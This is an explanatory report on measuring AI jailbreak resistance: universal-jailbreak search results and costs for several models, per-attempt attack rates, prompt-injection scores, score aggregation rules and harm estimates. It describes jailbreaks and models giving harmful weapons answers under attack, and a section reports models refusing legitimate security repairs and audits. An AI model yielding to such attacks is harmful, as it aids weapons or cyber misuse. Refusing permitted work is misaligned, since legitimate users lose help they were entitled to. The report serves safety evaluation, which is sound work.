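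The 360 harmful requests include 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions that outside experts reviewed, and half state a harmful aim openly. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain (75%).

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team screened the attacks. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least four. It then tried the remaining attacks on 24 other requests, and only those that worked on at least half went on to the full set of 72.

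The researchers also sent each plain request to each model ten times and counted any harmful answer among the ten. The table compares those results with the number of universal jailbreaks.

| Model | Plain requests answered at least once (of 360) | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
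| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

On plain requests, Gemini was almost indistinguishable from the two strongest models, but it had 249 universal jailbreaks that testing with plain requests alone would have missed. Grok had 448 universal jailbreaks.

These results measure the gap more fairly than most of the tests described so far, because the plain and disguised prompts contain the same requests. In every domain where the team found a universal jailbreak for Gemini, the model's safe rate was at least 98% on plain requests, even with ten tries per request. Under that jailbreak it was at most 25%, a drop of at least 73 points. For Grok, the drop was at least 65 points. Each drop came from a single attack, not from counting the worst of many attempts on each request, though the team chose those attacks from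 1,500.

The expert, who knew what tends to work, found universal jailbreaks far more often than random search did. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. A skilled attacker could therefore expect to find a universal jailbreak for Grok within the first few tries, so the $58 estimate, which comes from random search, would be too high for such a person.

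But the expert's attacks tended to succeed most in the same domains as the random ones (a rank correlation of 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks more effective against weak points that random search had already found. A developer could therefore find many of its own weak points with a cheap automated search.

### Biology and the effect of added filters

Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. Biology is also where all four providers most consistently blocked requests before the model produced anything. The table shows the share of plain requests blocked this way, averaged over the two kinds of request, and the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak for the two weaker models.

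| Domain | Claude Fable 5, blocked (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost | Grok 4.5, blocked (%) | Grok 4.5, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 100 | 1 | 1 | $307 | 39 | $102 |
| Biological | 100 | 90 | 99 | none found | 82 | none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100 | 11 | 0 | $393 | 6 | $136 |
| Explosives | 100 | 8 | 0 | $316 | 0 | $164 |
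| Cyber | 100 | 88 | 0 | $581 | 0 | $206 |

Filters seem to have made the difference for Gemini and Grok. Both resisted random search only in the domain where a filter blocked most plain requests. Partial blocking didn't seem to help much, since Grok's filter stopped 39% of plain chemical requests but chemistry was still its easiest domain to break.

A model can resist these attacks without blocking most requests in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol's filter stopped just 1% of plain chemical requests, yet the team found no universal jailbreak there either. The model's own training may have been enough, or other layers may have caught the attacks. Timm and colleagues recommend several independent layers, including filters on answers, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and classifiers that read its internal activity. But they didn't switch any layer off, so they couldn't measure how much each one contributes.

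A developer can also strengthen a model's defenses in one domain but not in others. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 but none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

Errors by the automated judge may make biology look somewhat safer than it is. Three automated checks decided whether an answer was relevant, complied with the request and contained enough of the harmful content. FAR.AI's testers checked 600 responses by hand and found that the judge had missed 33% of the harmful biology answers. If it missed a third at random, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average and reach the 75% bar less than one time in ten.

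The judge's misses probably don't explain the whole result. It also missed 27% of harmful answers about explosives, so even an attack that always worked would, on average, score slightly below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. The team still found universal jailbreaks for both models in that domain, and for Grok 4.3 in biology. The judge may be better at recognising the detailed answers that the strongest attacks produce.

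False alarms matter much less here than for a worst-case safe rate. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe responses, which could hardly make a weak attack appear to succeed 54 times out of 72.

### What finding nothing means

A search that finds no universal jailbreak shows only that the model resisted the attacks tried, at the budget used. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

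None of the 1,000 random attacks succeeded, so the 95% upper limit on the share that would work is about 0.3%. That could still be many attacks, because the 67 techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. If one in 10,000 worked, there would be roughly 10,000 universal jailbreaks, and a random sample of 1,000 combinations would miss all of them about nine times out of ten.

The estimate of over $14,200 comes from the same kind of statistical limit. If a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker using this search would probably have to spend at least that much on average to find one. The figure is the same for all twelve combinations of model and domain in which random search found nothing, even though the models' prices differ, so it is better treated as a shared cut-off than as an estimate for Claude or GPT in particular.

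The published costs also mix two methods. The team calculated the $58 and $278 figures by dividing its spending by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The costs by domain and the $14,200 limit are instead based on an attacker who stops at the first jailbreak that passes a reliability check. This is why the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards is $24 in the announcement but $206 in the report's table. Under the second method, the limit is 69 to 139 times the cost of breaking Grok and 24 to 46 times the cost of breaking Gemini, depending on the domain.

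The announcement also says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". The report doesn't support that, since neither random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

A model with no universal jailbreak can still have a worst-case safe rate below 100%. An attack that works on 60% of a domain's requests doesn't count as universal, but two such attacks could together break every request. Timm and colleagues don't report a worst-case safe rate, but their data would allow one for the 40 requests in the first round of screening, which were tested against all 1,500 attacks.

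They also left out adaptive attacks, which they describe as particularly effective against the most robust models but much more expensive. The test is therefore weakest for the models with the best results, Claude and GPT. It clearly separates them from Grok and Gemini, but it provides little evidence of how they would fare against a determined expert.

### Experts with more time

The team Xander Davies leads at the UK government's AI Security Institute has spent two years testing safeguards with most of the leading developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from some time after GPT-5's release in August 2025, Davies reported that the team had broken every system it tested. But the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months.

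Davies's definition of a universal jailbreak is in some ways stricter than FAR.AI's. He describes it as a recipe that consistently produces harmful and accurate information over the many exchanges a dangerous project would require. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were correct.

The two findings are compatible because FAR.AI's search tried a fixed list of attacks, while a human expert can spend hours studying one set of safeguards. Both findings also fit the idea that resistance to jailbreaks comes from work on safeguards, not from general capability. Davies found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks.

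His figures are for 2025 models, though, so they can't show how long the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would last. Safeguards have probably improved since then. FAR.AI's newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), reported critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, including the safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. By July 2026, Timm and colleagues considered OpenAI's and Anthropic's current safeguards much more robust, though "still imperfect".

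Developers' own reports don't settle this question. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, companies usually compare a model with its predecessor, as Google DeepMind did in its model card for Gemini 3 Flash. That comparison doesn't show how a model's safeguards compare with a competitor's.

### Gray Swan's results from late 2026

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety company Gray Swan, has newer results for chemical and biological weapons. Gray Swan keeps its test requests private so that developers can't train on them. It tests single messages and longer conversations, and reports the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards. The table gives the rates for three models from November 2026.

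| Model | Chemical, per attempt (%) | Biological, per attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 |

These rates are low, but they apply to single attempts. If every biological request had the same independent chance of breaking on each try, 30 tries would break 59% of them on GPT-6.2 Astra and 85% on Gemini 4 Neon. Those shares would be lower if some requests were harder to break than others, and they could be higher if the attacker adapted.

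All three models did slightly worse on biology than on chemistry, whereas biology was the best-defended domain in FAR.AI's July test. This suggests that biology's advantage may not hold for other attacks. It isn't evidence that biological safeguards have weakened, because the two tests used different requests, attacks and models.

The tracker also found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, according to the news site iAfrica's summary of a TechCrunch report. No figures accompany the finding. It could mean that safeguards become easier to bypass as a conversation goes on, or only that repeated attempts give an attacker more chances to succeed. Success rates for each successive attempt, reported separately for new and continuing conversations, would show which is happening.

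Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people attack unnamed models for prizes, and it uses attacks from these contests in its tests. In a contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures don't separate weapons requests from other goals.

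About three quarters of the participants never broke a model, while the other 1,179 averaged 133 breaks each. Some of them may have been more persistent, but the numbers are also consistent with attackers reusing a method that worked. An average over everyone who tries therefore understates what the most successful attackers can do.

The tracker also scores prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. This is a different risk, because the user may have asked for something harmless and is often the victim. iAfrica reports that Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attacks 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. The rate was 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

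Those rates are for up to 15 attacks, while the chemical and biological rates are for one attempt, so the two aren't comparable even for the same model. A model that scores well against hidden instructions also won't necessarily refuse to help its own user build a weapon.

### The cost in wrongly refused requests

Claude Fable 5's filter blocked all 360 plain requests, which is the right result for harmful ones, but Timm and colleagues didn't test how often it also blocks legitimate users such as students or vaccine researchers. Their results show that two developers had closed much of the gap for static attacks, but not how much this hindered legitimate users.

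There are signs that models' caution hinders legitimate work in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often ask about the same things. Ruby on Rails (2026), a project that makes software for building websites, tests AI models on programming tasks. Gemini 3.7 Flash refused to fix a security flaw because of the bug report's wording. Claude Fable 5 had earlier balked at a security audit written in the style of a penetration test (an attack on a system with its owner's permission), and failed all three attempts.

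Ruby on Rails found that the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, seemed less likely to mistake a legitimate security task for a threat. Anthropic may therefore have reduced wrongful refusals, but a few programming tasks can't give a reliable rate or show whether the newer model remained as hard to attack. Testing its resistance to attack would require pairs of harmful and benign prompts like those in Scale AI's Fortress, with attacks applied to the harmful ones.

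Gemini 3.7 Flash's refusal also shows that one provider can have both problems. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Gemini 3.7 Flash, a newer and lighter model from the same company, refused to make a legitimate repair. The two models may have different safeguards, but excessive caution on plain requests doesn't guarantee resistance to attacks.

### Open-weight models and real-world harm

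Filters and monitoring protect only models that stay on a provider's servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them and alter the model itself. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the researcher Steph Guerra says her team found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from several open-weight models with near-frontier capabilities.

An attacker who can do that no longer needs a jailbreak, so the risk depends on how much knowledge the model contains, not on the unmodified model's worst-case safe rate. The open-weight scores in the MLCommons benchmark cover only attackers who can send prompts but haven't changed the model.

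Guerra also calls getting information from a model one small step towards an attack, because a person would still need to obtain materials, make and test the biological agent, and find a way to release it. RAND therefore recommends several defences besides stronger model safeguards, including screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting misuse early.

Evidence on how much models help with the practical work is limited. Hindustan Times describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with minimal experience in biology attempted laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four of those using AI models completed the core tasks, as did five of those with only the internet. The models often gave plausible but wrong answers. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial can't rule out a modest benefit, and newer models may be more useful.

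## How should scores be combined across modality, language and risk category?

No single rule for combining safety scores suits every purpose. An average lets strong results in one area hide weak results in another. Using the lowest score avoids that problem, but that score depends partly on chance and tends to fall as testers cover more areas. The choice of rule can also reverse rankings, as it does for Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL, both since superseded, in the January 2026 tests by Ma and colleagues.

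The results form a table in which each cell holds the score for one combination of modality, language and risk category, such as fraud requests in Thai with an image. With three modalities, 18 languages and 12 risk categories, a full table would have 648 cells. Real tests fill in only a few of them, and often produce just one score per benchmark that combines languages and risk categories.

### Six rules and what they assume

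Suppose there are C cells, and cell c has a safe rate s(c) based on n(c) prompts. Testers could combine the cells in any of these ways:

- Macro average = (1/C) × Σ s(c)
- Micro average = Σ n(c) × s(c) / Σ n(c)
- Severity-weighted mean = Σ w(c) × s(c) / Σ w(c), where w(c) is a weight for how serious the harm is
- Geometric mean = [s(1) × s(2) × … × s(C)]^(1/C)
- Mean of the worst tenth = the average of the m lowest scores, where m is C/10 rounded up
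- Minimum = the lowest s(c)

The macro average gives every cell equal weight, so the result depends on how testers divide up the risks. If they split cybercrime into four categories and keep fraud as one, cybercrime gets four times the weight of fraud.

The micro average gives more weight to cells with more prompts, but a cell may have more prompts only because they were easier to produce. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes a set of 43,090 prompts, of which 27,250 were about hate and 2,290 were about chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. There were so many hate prompts because the testers had filled templates with the names of many groups. A micro average would have given hate 63% of the weight and weapons 5%. If every cell has the same number of prompts, the macro and micro averages are equal.

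Severity weights make the priorities explicit, but someone has to decide how many points on hate speech are worth one point on weapons. The weighted score is also still an average, like the macro and micro averages, so a high enough score in one cell can offset a low score in another.

A low score reduces the geometric mean more than the macro average, but often not by much more. Qwen3-VL scored 45% on BBQ, the test of social bias, and between 77% and 97% on the other four text benchmarks. Its macro average was 80.2% and its geometric mean is 77.4%. The effect of one low score also shrinks as the number of cells grows. Halving one score lowers the geometric mean by 13% with five cells but by only 0.7% with 100. A single score of zero, however, makes the geometric mean zero. That would be harsh on a model that was tested on 100 requests and resisted every attack on none of them, since its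 true rate could be a few percent.

The geometric mean should also never be applied to unsafe rates, because it lets very good results outweigh very bad ones, the opposite of what testers want. A model with unsafe rates of 0.1% in one cell and 40% in another would have a geometric mean of only 2%.

Under the last two rules, a strong cell can't make up for a weak one. The minimum depends only on the weakest cell. The mean of the worst tenth is a little less strict because it averages several weak cells if there are enough of them. With 18 languages, it is the mean of the lowest two, and with ten or fewer cells, it is the same as the minimum.

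An average can hide a very low score in one category, as results for image generators show. Under the stronger of Ma and colleagues' two attacks, with refusals counted as safe, Nano Banana Pro had an average safe rate of 72% and Seedream 4.5 had 62%. The lowest category score was 67% for Nano Banana Pro but 16% for Seedream 4.5, which produced harmful images for most of the hate prompts. The two models were 11 points apart on average and 51 points apart in their lowest category scores.

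### How the choice changes the ranking

On the text benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro leads Qwen3-VL by 88.06% to 80.19% on the published macro average, which gives each of the five benchmarks a weight of 20%. Without BBQ, Gemini 3 Pro trails by 85.32% to 88.99%. If the other four benchmarks share the remaining weight equally, Qwen3-VL leads whenever BBQ has less than about 6% of the total.

Neither ranking is wrong. A company using a model to screen job applicants should care a lot about bias, while BBQ, a bias benchmark, is mostly irrelevant to a company worried about illicit requests. If models were ranked by their lowest score, Qwen3-VL would come last of the four text models compared earlier, behind even Grok 4.1 Fast, entirely because of its bias score.

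Gemini still leads on the micro average, but the exact averages are uncertain because it is unclear how many StrongREJECT prompts were used. Qwen3-VL's micro average is 87.6% if there were 331 prompts, as Ma and colleagues state, and 84.5% if there were 60, which fits the published scores.

The second reversal is in the attacks on image inputs. The table gives the safe rates, in percent, on the three sets of attack prompts, followed by the results of combining them in four ways.

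| | Prompts | Qwen3-VL | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLJailbreakBench | 2,738 | 60.57 | 61.61 |
| JailbreakV-28K | 360 | 86.17 | 74.32 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 5,040 | 89.94 | 90.38 |
| Macro average | | 78.89 | 75.44 |
| Micro average | | 79.89 | 79.99 |
| Geometric mean | | 77.7 | 74.5 |
| Minimum | | 60.57 | 61.61 |

Qwen3-VL leads by the macro average and the geometric mean, while Gemini leads very slightly by the micro average and the minimum. The rankings differ because of JailbreakV-28K, the only set on which Qwen3-VL did better. It contains 4% of the prompts but gets a third of the weight in the macro average.

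Gemini's two leads are too small to show a real difference. The micro averages differ by the equivalent of eight responses out of 8,138, and some responses may be missing, because neither model's score on JailbreakV-28K matches a whole number of safe responses out of 360. The minimums differ by 1 point, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points. Qwen3-VL's 12-point lead on JailbreakV-28K is too large to be due to chance. So the models are about equal on two sets, and Qwen3-VL is better on the third. These separate results are more informative than any of the four combined scores.

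On the image benchmarks without attacks, the order of the same two models also depends on the type of average. Qwen3-VL leads by the macro average (83.32% to 82.53%), but Gemini leads by the micro average (81.53% to 80.01%), because one dataset contains 78% of the prompts. Again, neither lead is clearly larger than the sampling error.

GPT-5.2, by contrast, comes first on the text benchmarks and the image attacks under all six rules. If one model scores at least as high as another in every cell, none of the rules can rank it lower, so it makes sense to check for this before arguing about weights.

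### What an attacker can choose

Scores don't all need to be combined the same way across modality, language and risk category. For a determined attacker, languages and modalities are alternative routes to the same goal, much like different attacks, whereas risk categories are different goals. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can translate the request, or send it as text rather than as a picture, but probably won't accept hateful content instead.

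This suggests taking the worst result across languages and modalities for each request, and keeping the risk categories separate. If s(i, l) is 1 when the model responds safely to request i in language l, and 0 otherwise, the share of requests that are safe in every language is

(1/N) × Σᵢ minₗ s(i, l).

The share of requests that a model handles safely in every language can be much lower than its score in its weakest language, because different requests may fail in different languages. Calculating this share requires testing the same requests in each language. Lingua-SafetyBench translated one set of requests into ten languages, so it could be used this way. Ma and colleagues' tests couldn't be, because they used different requests for text and images.

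The score in the worst language matters less for people who aren't trying to get past the safeguards. A person in distress who writes in Thai depends on how well the safeguards work in Thai, not in other languages. For ordinary users, a separate score for each language is therefore more useful than a minimum or an average. A developer who wants to estimate total harm could weight the scores by how many people use each language.

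### Measures that shouldn't share an average

The rules above all assume that every cell contains the same kind of measurement. Ma and colleagues' report also contains F1 scores, which measure how well a model classifies other people's content, and compliance rates, which measure how often its responses satisfy tests based on AI rules. All of these run from 0 to 100, but they measure different things.

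A safe rate of 60% means that the judge labelled 40% of responses harmful. An F1 score of 60 doesn't correspond to a percentage of responses, and it depends on the share of unsafe items in the dataset. Suppose a model flags 80% of unsafe items and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Its F1 score is 84 if half the items are unsafe but 59 if a tenth are, although the model is equally good at the task in both cases.

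The compliance tests include true-or-false questions, multiple-choice questions and open requests, some written as jailbreaks. A model guessing at random would get about half the true-or-false questions right, but a test of whether the model refuses to help build a weapon has no equivalent baseline for guessing.

Ma and colleagues don't average these measures into one score, but they plot them together on radar charts, which mark each score along a spoke and join the points into a shape. Each text model's chart has two spokes for image tests, three for text tests (one of them an F1 score) and three for compliance. According to the caption, larger and more symmetric shapes indicate stronger and more balanced safety.

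The area of the shape is misleading even when all the measures are of the same kind. Halving every score cuts the area to a quarter. On the eight measures in the charts, Grok 4.1 Fast's scores average a bit under two thirds of GPT-5.2's, but its shape has about two fifths of the area. The area also depends on the order of the spokes. With four spokes, scores of 100, 100, 50 and 50 make a shape 12.5% larger than the same scores in the order 100, 50, 100, 50.

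The measure chosen for each spoke also affects how safe a model looks. For text attacks, Ma and colleagues' leaderboard uses the attacked average, which is 54.26% for GPT-5.2, and they describe the model's chart as close to full on nearly every dimension. If that spoke showed the worst-case safe rate of 6% instead, the chart would have a deep notch. Separate bar charts for safe rates, F1 scores and compliance rates would avoid most of these problems.

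### The lowest score is partly bad luck

Suppose a model is exactly 90% safe in each of 18 languages, and testers send 100 prompts in each. By chance alone, the lowest score will average about 84% and the highest about 95%. A reader who saw those two numbers would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model has a serious language problem.

The effect grows as testers add cells. If they divide each language into ten risk categories, with 100 prompts per combination, the lowest of the 180 scores will average about 81%. A more thorough test therefore makes the same model look worse, and two minimums are comparable only if they come from similar numbers of cells of similar size.

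Small cells can also make the lowest score misleadingly low. Version 1.0 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark (Maple et al., 2026) has only 24 requests for each of its eleven hazard categories. A model that was truly 90% safe on plain requests in every category would, by chance, score about 80% in its lowest one.

Larger samples help, but only slowly. The lowest score would average about 87% with 400 prompts in each of the 18 languages, and about 88% with 1,000. Testers who can't run that many could run a small test in every language, then send fresh prompts in the languages with the lowest scores. If a low score was mostly bad luck, it will probably rise in the second test. The second score should be reported on its own, because bad luck in the first test would still lower an average of the two.

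Confidence intervals also help if they are adjusted for the number of cells. A score of 84 out of 100 has an ordinary 95% interval of about 76% to 89.9%, which just excludes 90%. In the example, at least one of the 18 languages would score 84% or lower slightly more than half the time, so testers would often report a weakness that doesn't exist. A standard correction for 18 comparisons widens the interval to about 70% to 92%.

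Draft guidance on automated benchmarks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026.

### Borrowing strength from other cells

Another remedy is to estimate all the cells together. If 17 languages score around 90% and one scores 84%, the other 17 are evidence that the low score is at least partly due to chance. A hierarchical model uses that evidence by pulling each score towards the overall average, a method known as partial pooling. In its simplest form,

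estimate for a cell = λ × its own score + (1 − λ) × the overall average,

where λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²). Here τ is the spread of the true safe rates across cells, and σ is the sampling error of the cell's own score.

With 100 prompts and a true rate of 90%, σ is 3 points. If the languages really differ by about as much (τ = 3), λ is 0.5 and the estimate for the lowest-scoring language is 87%, halfway between 84% and 90%. If the languages don't differ, λ is zero and the estimate is 90%. If they differ by 3 points but the score comes from 1,000 prompts, λ is about 0.9 and the estimate stays close to 84%. The model estimates τ from how much more the scores vary than chance would explain.

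A fuller version has separate terms for modality, language and risk category:

log[p / (1 − p)] = overall level + modality effect + language effect + category effect + an extra term for the particular combination,

where p is the probability of a safe response. This lets testers estimate a cell with few prompts, or even none, from related cells. But an estimate for an empty cell assumes that nothing unusual happens in that combination. Grok's 97% safe rate in English and 3% in Chinese under one attack is a warning against relying on that assumption.

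Partial pooling can also hide a real weakness. Suppose 17 languages are 90% safe and one is 80% safe, and testing each with 100 prompts gives exactly those scores. Pooling would raise the estimate for the weak language to about 86% or 87%. That is reasonable if the aim is to reduce the average error across all languages, but not if the aim is to find the weakest one. Testers should publish the raw scores too, and retest any language that looks weak.

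*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, February 2026) recommends models of this general kind, called generalized linear mixed models. It tries them on 22 language models and three benchmarks, one of them multilingual. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the mixed models gave similar estimates to ordinary averages but often with narrower intervals. The mixed models need more assumptions, some of which can be checked against the data.

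The NIST work also separates two questions that a single score can blur: how well a model does on a benchmark's prompts, and how well it would do on the wider population of similar prompts. Estimates for the wider population have wider intervals because they account for chance in which prompts the benchmark included, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. For safety, performance on the wider population is usually what matters, since attackers won't limit themselves to the benchmark's prompts. However, it doesn't cover new kinds of attack.

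Mixed models can also show whether an AI model fails on the same questions each time or is inconsistent on all of them. The models that NIST tested averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about tables and one about logical arguments. On the table task, their answers to the same question were more consistent, but their performance varied more between questions. This distinction would also be useful in safety testing, because it affects how well a model withstands repeated attempts to make it fail. But Keller and colleagues tested ability rather than safety, so the method may not work as well when nearly all the scores are close to 0% or 100%.

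### How MLCommons changed its overall grade

MLCommons has used both the minimum and a pooled average. Its 2024 draft benchmark graded 13 models in seven hazard categories and took each model's lowest grade as its overall grade, to reduce the risk of overstating its safety. Five models received the worst overall grade, "high risk", but only three received it in every category, so an average could have given the other two a better result.

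Each category grade depended on how the model's share of unsafe responses compared with a reference model's, and a share more than four times as high meant high risk. The reference rate was 0.3% for weapons and 3.0% for sex-related crimes, so a model with 2% unsafe responses in both would be high risk on weapons but moderate risk on sex-related crimes.

These thresholds are based on what existing models achieve, not on how serious the harm is. The reference rate for child sexual exploitation was 0.9%, which made the limit for a high-risk grade three times as lenient as the one for weapons. The MLCommons draft notes that fixed thresholds would probably need to differ between hazards because some are much more harmful than others, but that there was too little evidence to set them.

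The first full version replaced the lowest grade with a pooled one. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines the overall score as the share of unsafe responses among all responses in twelve hazard categories, which is 100% minus the micro average. The table shows how this score becomes a grade. Each category is graded the same way.

| Grade | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | at most 0.1% of responses |
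| Very Good | at most half the reference rate |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | at least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | at least 3 times the reference rate |

Pooling makes the overall grade less sensitive to chance, but it can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the twelve categories have equal numbers of prompts and the reference rate is 1% in each. A model that responded unsafely to 6% of weapons prompts and to no others would have an overall rate of 0.5% and an overall grade of Very Good, but its weapons grade would be Poor. Under the 2024 rule, the weapons result would have set the overall grade.

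The reference rate is the higher of the unsafe-response rates of the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. As small models improve, the same grade will become harder to get, so grades from different years aren't equivalent. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that none of the 39 models in the October 2025 text test earned the top grade, Excellent, even on plain requests, where three earned Very Good.

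Ghosh and colleagues consider judge errors the largest source of uncertainty they observed. Their judge flags many safe responses as unsafe, but it does so for the reference models too, which cancels out part of the effect. The remaining uncertainty can still span more than one grade. Category grades are also imprecise because an unsafe response counts under the prompt's category even if the harm belongs to another. For example, a response to a defamation prompt could help with fraud but would still count under defamation.

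MLCommons didn't combine modalities in the 2025 version of its jailbreak benchmark. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* gives the average drop in safety under attack separately for text and for images with text, which is sensible because the two tests had little in common.

Goel and colleagues suggest that, before releasing a system, organisations set a maximum acceptable drop in safety under attack for each hazard. These limits can be stricter for more severe hazards, and they prevent a good result in one category from offsetting a bad result in another. But a model that was already unsafe on plain requests would pass, because its safe rate could not drop much further, so the organisation would also need to set a minimum safe rate under attack.

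### One headline score or a profile?

Ghosh and colleagues give a practical reason for a headline grade. People without technical training have to make yes-or-no decisions about whether to buy, release or permit a system, and a table of 648 cells wouldn't help most of them. Developers could also advertise whichever cells look best, and a fixed overall rule makes that harder.

The case for a profile is that different users face different risks. A school choosing a tutor for children and a company choosing a coding assistant could reasonably rank the same two models in opposite orders. A headline score gives both the same ranking, based on weights that most readers never see. It can also distort developers' priorities, since fixing an easy, common failure may improve a pooled average more than fixing a rare and dangerous one.

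Ma and colleagues argue that safety isn't a single quantity and should be reported as a profile, although their report begins with leaderboards. MLCommons publishes both an overall grade and a grade for each hazard. In a pilot programme for assessing the risks of AI, NIST (2025) combined different kinds of evidence in what it calls measurement trees, a method it describes as transparent and customizable. A reader who disagrees with how a tree combines its evidence could, in principle, change that step and see how the result changes.

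The evidence favours publishing both average and worst-case scores, and fixing the rule for combining them before the results are known. An average is a reasonable headline for comparing models on everyday harms, where no single category dominates, but a poor one for weapons or child sexual exploitation, because good behaviour elsewhere does not make up for a failure there. Those categories need their own limits, and enough prompts to tell a real failure from an unlucky sample.

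## What should a safety report state, and which number suits which decision?

A safety report should state how often the model answers plain harmful requests, how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts, and how often the model refuses harmless requests. The first number matters most for everyday use, while the second matters most for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

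People disagree about how much weight the worst case deserves. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published attack success rates can't be used to settle the question because they don't measure the same thing.

### One working attack, or the number of people who use it

In computer security, a system's defenses have failed if attackers have one reliable way in, however many other ways are closed. The same reasoning applies to AI safeguards because people can share a jailbreak that works and use it instead of the attacks that fail. A press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls a universal jailbreak "a reusable key".

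Attackers can also take a refused request to another company's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore argues that the ecosystem's security depends heavily on the weakest frontier models people can reach.

The opposing view starts with how many people try to jailbreak a model, how hard they try, and what they gain. Most users never look for a jailbreak, and many who do don't find one. Even in Gray Swan's November contest, only 26% of participants broke a model. Successful attackers also differ in what they can do. According to Business Standard, Microsoft says people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the jailbreak technique alone.

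### Counting harm instead of failures

The exposure view amounts to a sum over groups of users:

expected harm = Σ n × p × h,

where n is the number of people or requests in a group, p is the chance of success, and h is the extra harm from each success, beyond what the person could have done without the model.

Suppose a model receives a million plain harmful requests in a year and gives a harmful answer to 2% of them, or 20,000. Another thousand people try persistently to get past the safeguards, and 94% of them eventually succeed, which adds 940. In the table, each harmful answer to a plain request counts as one unit of harm, and the harm from each successful persistent user varies.

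| Harm per determined user who succeeds | Total from plain requests | Total from determined users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 940 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 9,400 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 94,000 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 940,000 |

The order reverses once a determined user does about 21 times as much harm as a casual one. A gap that large seems unlikely if both want insults, but is easily possible if the casual users want insults and the determined ones want help with a cyberattack.

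Severity also changes what a developer should fix. If each determined user who succeeds causes 100 units of harm, halving those users' success rate would prevent 47,000 units, while halving the failure rate on plain requests would prevent 10,000.

The 94% success rate is probably too high for most groups of people. It matches the share of requests on which GPT-5.2, since superseded, failed in the test by Ma and colleagues, but a share of requests isn't a share of users. If determined users succeeded only as often as the contest participants, about 262 of the thousand would succeed, and each would have to do about 76 times as much harm to reverse the order.

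The example also assumes that attackers don't share their methods. Suppose one publishes a jailbreak that works 75% of the time, and people use it for a tenth of the million requests. Those 100,000 requests would produce 75,000 harmful answers, and the other 900,000 would produce 18,000. The total of 93,000 is more than four times the original figure. A worst-case result therefore matters even to someone who cares only about exposure, unless the developer can block a published attack before many people copy it.

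### How serious is a particular jailbreak?

In June 2026, a disagreement over the severity of a jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 off the market for three weeks. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes how Amazon got past the model's cyber safeguards by presenting a security exercise as ordinary code repair. The US government then restricted exports of the model. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. Techzine agreed, because less capable models, including the open Kimi K2.7, could find the same security holes, but it acknowledged knowing little about the specifics.

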